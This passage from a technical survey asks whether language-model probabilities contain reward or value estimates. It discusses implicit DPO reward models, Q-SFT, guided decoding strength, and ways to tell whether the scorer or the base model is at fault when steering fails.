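After ordinary training, the rewards were almost useless for ranking outputs, which counts against the claim that such training makes logits into reward estimates. But the free constants may explain part of the result, because each test included outputs for many different prompts, and the total reward includes the arbitrary value $V_q(x)$ of the prompt. Variation in this value could hide a real relationship between log-probability and quality. IQLearn's penalty restricts the constants as well as changing the policy. Comparing several outputs for the same prompt would remove the problem and match what the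 theorem of Li, Xu and colleagues covers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards that do subtract a reference. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference data and loss. The implicit kind uses DPO's log-ratio as its reward. The explicit kind computes its reward by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and a learned weight vector. Across six language models, the implicit kind was less robust to paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the preference data, it did about as well as the explicit kind or better.

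Their explanation is that training an implicit reward model changes the probabilities of specific tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An explicit reward model depends on the wording mainly through the hidden states, which can be similar for two answers with the same meaning. This suggests that a scorer that uses hidden states for steering may capture reward information that is harder to get from token probabilities.

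Razin and colleagues also rule out the explanation that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers before it can recognize them. They trained one to judge Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but could not generate any correct cycles.

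Their theorem explains how this is possible. The log-ratio can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If the starting model finds a correct cycle once in a billion attempts and $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the trained model can achieve this margin while finding one no more than about 2.7 times in a billion. A model that fails to generate correct answers may therefore still have log-ratios that contain information about them. Both kinds of model in these experiments had learned from preference labels, so the results are not direct evidence about the raw logits of a pre-trained model.

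### Training probabilities to become Q-values

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) aim to use a pre-trained model's output layer for Q-learning without adding a separate value head. They state that Q-values do not follow naturally from the model's probabilities, so they train the model further to change what those probabilities mean.

Their method weights the usual next-token loss. If a token in the data has an estimated value $w$ between 0 and 1, the loss gives weight $w$ to that token and spreads the remaining $1-w$ equally over the rest of the vocabulary. The estimates for later tokens supply $w$, as in other kinds of Q-learning. The trained probability $p$ of a token then satisfies

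$$Q^*(s,a) \ge p(a \mid s) \ge \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is how often the data contains the token at that prefix and $Q^*$ is the best achievable reward, without a KL penalty. (The theorem excludes tokens whose value is close to zero.)

Suppose two tokens have values of 0.8 and 0.2, and writers choose them equally often. Ordinary training gives each a probability of 0.5. The weighted loss gives them about 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining half of the probability spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing by the data frequency of 0.5 recovers the values. Hong and colleagues divide this way when they calculate the targets for earlier tokens.

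The logarithm of the lower bound is $\log\pi_{\text{data}} + \log Q^*$, which has the same form as Yang and Klein's rule, a prior plus the logarithm of an estimated success rate. Q-SFT thus learns a sum that guidance would calculate with two networks. The design shows that an output layer can hold value estimates after suitable training. The original probabilities aren't enough for this, because two tokens that writers use equally often get the same probability even if their rewards differ.

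### What the size of the correction can show

Steering experiments offer less direct evidence about the original logits. One natural measure is how much correction the base model needs. For a yes/no reward, forcing success with exact values requires less KL divergence the more often the base model already succeeds. A small correction therefore shows that the base model already favours successful texts, but not that it ranks tokens by their consequences, because it may succeed often on a task where most plausible tokens lead to a correct answer.

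The divergence in a real experiment also depends on the scorer and the decoding rule. On MATH, Controlled Decoding diverged much further than Q♯ from the same base models, so the difference can't come from the base logits.

The tuned guidance strength is also hard to interpret. If a scorer's values are all half their true size, doubling the strength gives the same steered probabilities as the true values would at the original strength. A high strength might mean that the base logits don't already reflect the reward, that the scorer compresses its values, or that the researchers wanted a larger change. A low one might be a precaution against noisy values.

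Cases where a value scorer repairs the base model's shortcut are more informative because they involve a specific token whose value is known. On new star graphs, a value scorer corrected the base model's guesses at the first node. So for that reward and model, though not necessarily for others, training had not turned the logits into reward estimates at the first node, where they mattered most.

A stronger test would use many prefixes where the tokens' true values differ. Researchers could estimate each candidate token's success rate from the base model's completions and check whether the better tokens have higher log-probabilities than their ordinary frequency would predict. They could also train one scorer with access to the base model's logits and another without it. If the logits contain the reward, the scorer with access to them should need less data.

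### Why a failed run usually points to the scorer

In theory, if the base model solves a problem even 1% of the time by itself, strong guidance with exact values would almost always solve it. So when a steered model often fails on such a problem, poor base logits are the less likely explanation. Either the values are wrong or the decoding procedure departs from the rule, for example by using expected rewards at high strength or by leaving good tokens off a shortlist.

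The MATH results fit this pattern, since a majority vote over unguided answers beat a single steered answer. The base model could evidently produce many correct answers that it didn't produce with steering.

The prior becomes a more plausible cause when success is extremely rare. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, exact guidance at beta = 0.1 raises the rate to only 2.2%. A smaller beta would help in theory, but the scorer would be weak because it would have almost no successful examples to learn from.

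To separate these causes, researchers can first sample the unguided model many times to estimate its success rate. If it succeeds often enough, they can replace the scorer's values at a few important prefixes with success rates measured from new completions. If results improve, the scorer was probably the problem. If accurate values don't help, they can then check the shortlist, the sampling temperature and the formula that converts values into logit changes.
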